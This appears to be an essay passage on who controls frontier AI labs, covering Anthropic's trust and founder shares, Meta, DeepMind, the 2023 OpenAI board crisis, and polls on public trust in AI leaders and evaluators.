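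Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. The company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees, with special shares that let it elect and remove directors. Anthropic designed the trust to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company, and they choose their own successors. In early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board had seven directors. The trust elects four of them, ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders had elected one more.

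One of the trust's four board seats was vacant, and Amodei, as chief executive, breaks ties. If the three directors the trust had elected voted to dismiss him and the other three voted against, he could, on a simple reading of the rule, decide the vote in his own favour, though a court might object. If the trust filled the vacant seat, its directors could outvote the others four to three.

A large enough majority of shareholders can also amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grows over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders can't see how large a majority is required now.

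For its IPO, Anthropic proposed adding a special share that would give its seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the trust would continue to elect most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. One trustee, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, is an expert on financial crises but has no background in AI safety.

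**Meta and xAI.** Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares the founders' share to the arrangements that those two use. They hold shares with extra votes. If a founder owns a fraction $s$ of a company in shares with ten votes each, and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder's part of the vote is

$$v = \frac{10s}{10s + (1-s)}$$

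Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta but holds roughly 60 per cent of the votes, so nobody at the company can remove him. He would keep his majority with any stake above one-eleventh, or about 9 per cent. The comparison with Anthropic is fair up to a point, but Amodei shares his votes with six other founders and does not choose most of the directors, so his colleagues could still remove him.

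**Google DeepMind.** Hassabis is the easiest of the five to dismiss, but that makes a lab head safer only if the people with the power to dismiss him want what the public wants. Hassabis reports to Sundar Pichai, who could replace him. Pichai answers to Alphabet's shareholders, and Google's founders hold about half of the votes. These shareholders might remove Hassabis for being too slow as readily as for being too reckless. In 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind had spent years asking for a legal structure that would give it more independence, and that Google had refused.

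### What boards can learn from 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's directors had the kind of power that people who distrust lab heads ask for. They could dismiss Altman at any time, and their legal duty was to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. Their attempt to remove him failed because almost all the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them.

The legal right to dismiss someone is therefore worth little unless the company can survive its use. Let $r$ be the chance that a dismissal lasts, $B$ the benefit if it does, and $C$ the damage if it doesn't. Dismissing the head makes sense only if

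$$rB > (1-r)C, \quad \text{or} \quad r > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If a failed attempt to remove a lab head does three times as much damage as a successful one does good, the directors should be more than 75 per cent sure that the removal will last before they try it. A popular lab head can therefore be safe from a board that has good reasons to distrust them, and the lab head probably knows this.

The directors could have improved their chances. They gave the public almost no reasons, relied heavily on second-hand evidence, and appointed an interim chief executive, Murati, who wanted Altman to stay. A board that expects to use its power should have evidence it can show the staff on the first morning and a successor who accepts the decision. It would also help to know how the staff will react. The employee representative proposed in the Brookings article could have told OpenAI's directors that, but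 might also have warned Altman.

This makes one part of Anthropic's structure look worrying. If its trustees turned against Amodei, employees with valuable shares could side with the founders, much as OpenAI's employees sided with Altman. Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, and would also have a formal vote.

### Leaders shape the structures too

People who think character matters can reply that lab heads design many of these structures and later change them. Anthropic's founders created the trust though no law required it, and then gave themselves a share with most of the general votes. Zuckerberg has kept his extra votes at Meta since the company went public. Altman led OpenAI through its reorganisation.

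A structure is also some evidence about the person who built it. Someone who expects to behave badly would not want others to be able to dismiss them, so accepting that risk suggests that a leader expects to behave well. By this test, Amodei and Altman both have mixed records. Amodei let outsiders elect most of his board, but the founders and employees can overrule them. Altman said in 2023 that the board's power over him was important, but three of the four directors who used it to fire him lost their seats when he came back. Zuckerberg has never given anyone the power to dismiss him.

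A lab head can also decide whether to give in to outside pressure. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop limits that stopped the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei refused, and the government blacklisted the company. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $200 million, but the blacklisting threatened its sales to other government contractors. Competition and investors both gave Amodei reasons to agree, and a different chief executive could easily have signed, so this is a fairly clear case in which the person mattered.

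The refusal had less effect on the military. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day, and Altman said it contained similar limits. If those limits hold, Amodei's stand may have helped to make them normal. If they don't, the Pentagon just changed supplier, as the argument from incentives would predict. The refusal was also good publicity. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) found in May that people from both parties praised Anthropic for refusing, and some thought the blacklisting showed the company was right.

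### What the public thinks of lab heads

Most Americans do not trust technology leaders as a group. Ludwig (2026), in *Key finding*, reports a Pew Research Center survey from November 2026 in which 33 per cent of adults had confidence in them to act in the public's best interests. *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) reports that only 4 per cent had a great deal of confidence and 22 per cent had none. Confidence was about as low in elected officials, at 32 per cent, but higher in business leaders, at 38 per cent, and the military, at 75 per cent.

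An earlier Pew Research Center survey, *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, found that 77 per cent of adults had confidence in scientists, 44 points more than technology leaders got. A lab head therefore has a lot to gain from being seen as a scientist. The appeal probably isn't equal across parties, since 90 per cent of Democrats but only 65 per cent of Republicans had confidence in scientists. By contrast, Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from one point in 2024.

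Amodei hasn't benefited much from the public's regard for scientists. In August 2026, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) gives these shares who said yes:

- Satya Nadella, 35 per cent
- Sam Altman, 31 per cent
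- Elon Musk, 30 per cent
- Mark Zuckerberg, 29 per cent
- Sundar Pichai, 26 per cent
- Dario Amodei, 24 per cent

Only Peter Thiel and Alex Karp, of the data company Palantir, did worse than Amodei in the poll. Gizmodo puts distrust of Altman at about 75 per cent, which would bring him level with Amodei, but *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) gives 69 per cent, as does TechSpot. Hassabis was not on the list, so we can't infer much from the poll about researchers in general.

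Amodei's low score may have a lot to do with how few people have heard of him. In April, Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) found that 50 per cent of adults were not familiar with him. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) put the figure for Altman at 31 per cent. The reported answers to CNBC's question add up to about 100 per cent, so people who didn't recognise a name probably had to choose "trust" or "don't trust", and many would choose "don't trust".

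Suppose that everyone who didn't know a name chose "don't trust", and that young people know these two men about as well as other adults do. Among people who know each man, $0.24/0.50$, or 48 per cent, would then trust Amodei and $0.31/0.69$, or 45 per cent, would trust Altman, so their order would reverse. The first assumption is extreme, but Verasight's own question also put Amodei ahead. Among people with a favourable or unfavourable opinion, 48 per cent were favourable to Amodei and 39 per cent to Altman. Anthropic also ranked 15th of 100 companies for reputation in the Axios poll, far better than its chief executive's score would suggest.

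These polls are more informative about who people want in charge of AI than about whom to trust, since most respondents have never read a safety framework or a deposition, and many are reacting to a face or a product. In the CNBC survey, 40 per cent said the federal government must set the rules for AI, 36 per cent preferred an independent expert body, and only 8 per cent wanted no regulation. Anthropic's survey of 52,000 people, which 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026) summarises, found that 15 per cent trusted AI companies to manage what they build. Most of the public therefore seems to agree with Marcus that character isn't enough.

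### Why distrust makes oversight harder to agree on

Olson argues that this distrust delays strict rules, because people who distrust the labs also distrust the rules that the labs propose. When the four leading American labs backed the idea of pacing in September, the investor Gavin Baker replied that he did not want "a few humans in control of intelligence". Others repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Businesses that rely on cheap models, many of which are Chinese, feared that they would lose access to them under new rules.

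The labs also have to agree on who will check them. Many safety organisations employ former OpenAI or Anthropic staff, use the labs' models for free in their research, or take money from donors who worry about extinction. Sceptics already object to METR on such grounds. If each of the four labs independently had a 70 per cent chance of accepting an evaluator, the chance of all four accepting it would be only 24 per cent ($0.7^4$). If a more trusted evaluator raised each lab's chance to 90 per cent, the chance of all four accepting it would be 66 per cent.

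Self-regulation would avoid some of this, but Olson points to Meta's "largely toothless" Oversight Board as an example of how it can fail. Government oversight also has a trust problem, since Americans have no more confidence in elected officials than in technology leaders.

Amodei has called the public's view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust", Common Dreams reports. Stewart and Tanner (2026), in *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z’s trust in AI*, think that trust will return only after governments provide real protections, such as for workers and for people whose creative work the labs use. If they and Olson are both right, the public won't trust the labs until there are rules, and the people who would have to agree on the rules don't trust one another enough to write them.

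One solution would be an evaluator that none of the labs helped create. Some people with connections in Washington told Axios they were thinking of starting one. They would still need staff who understand frontier models, and most people who do have worked at a frontier lab.
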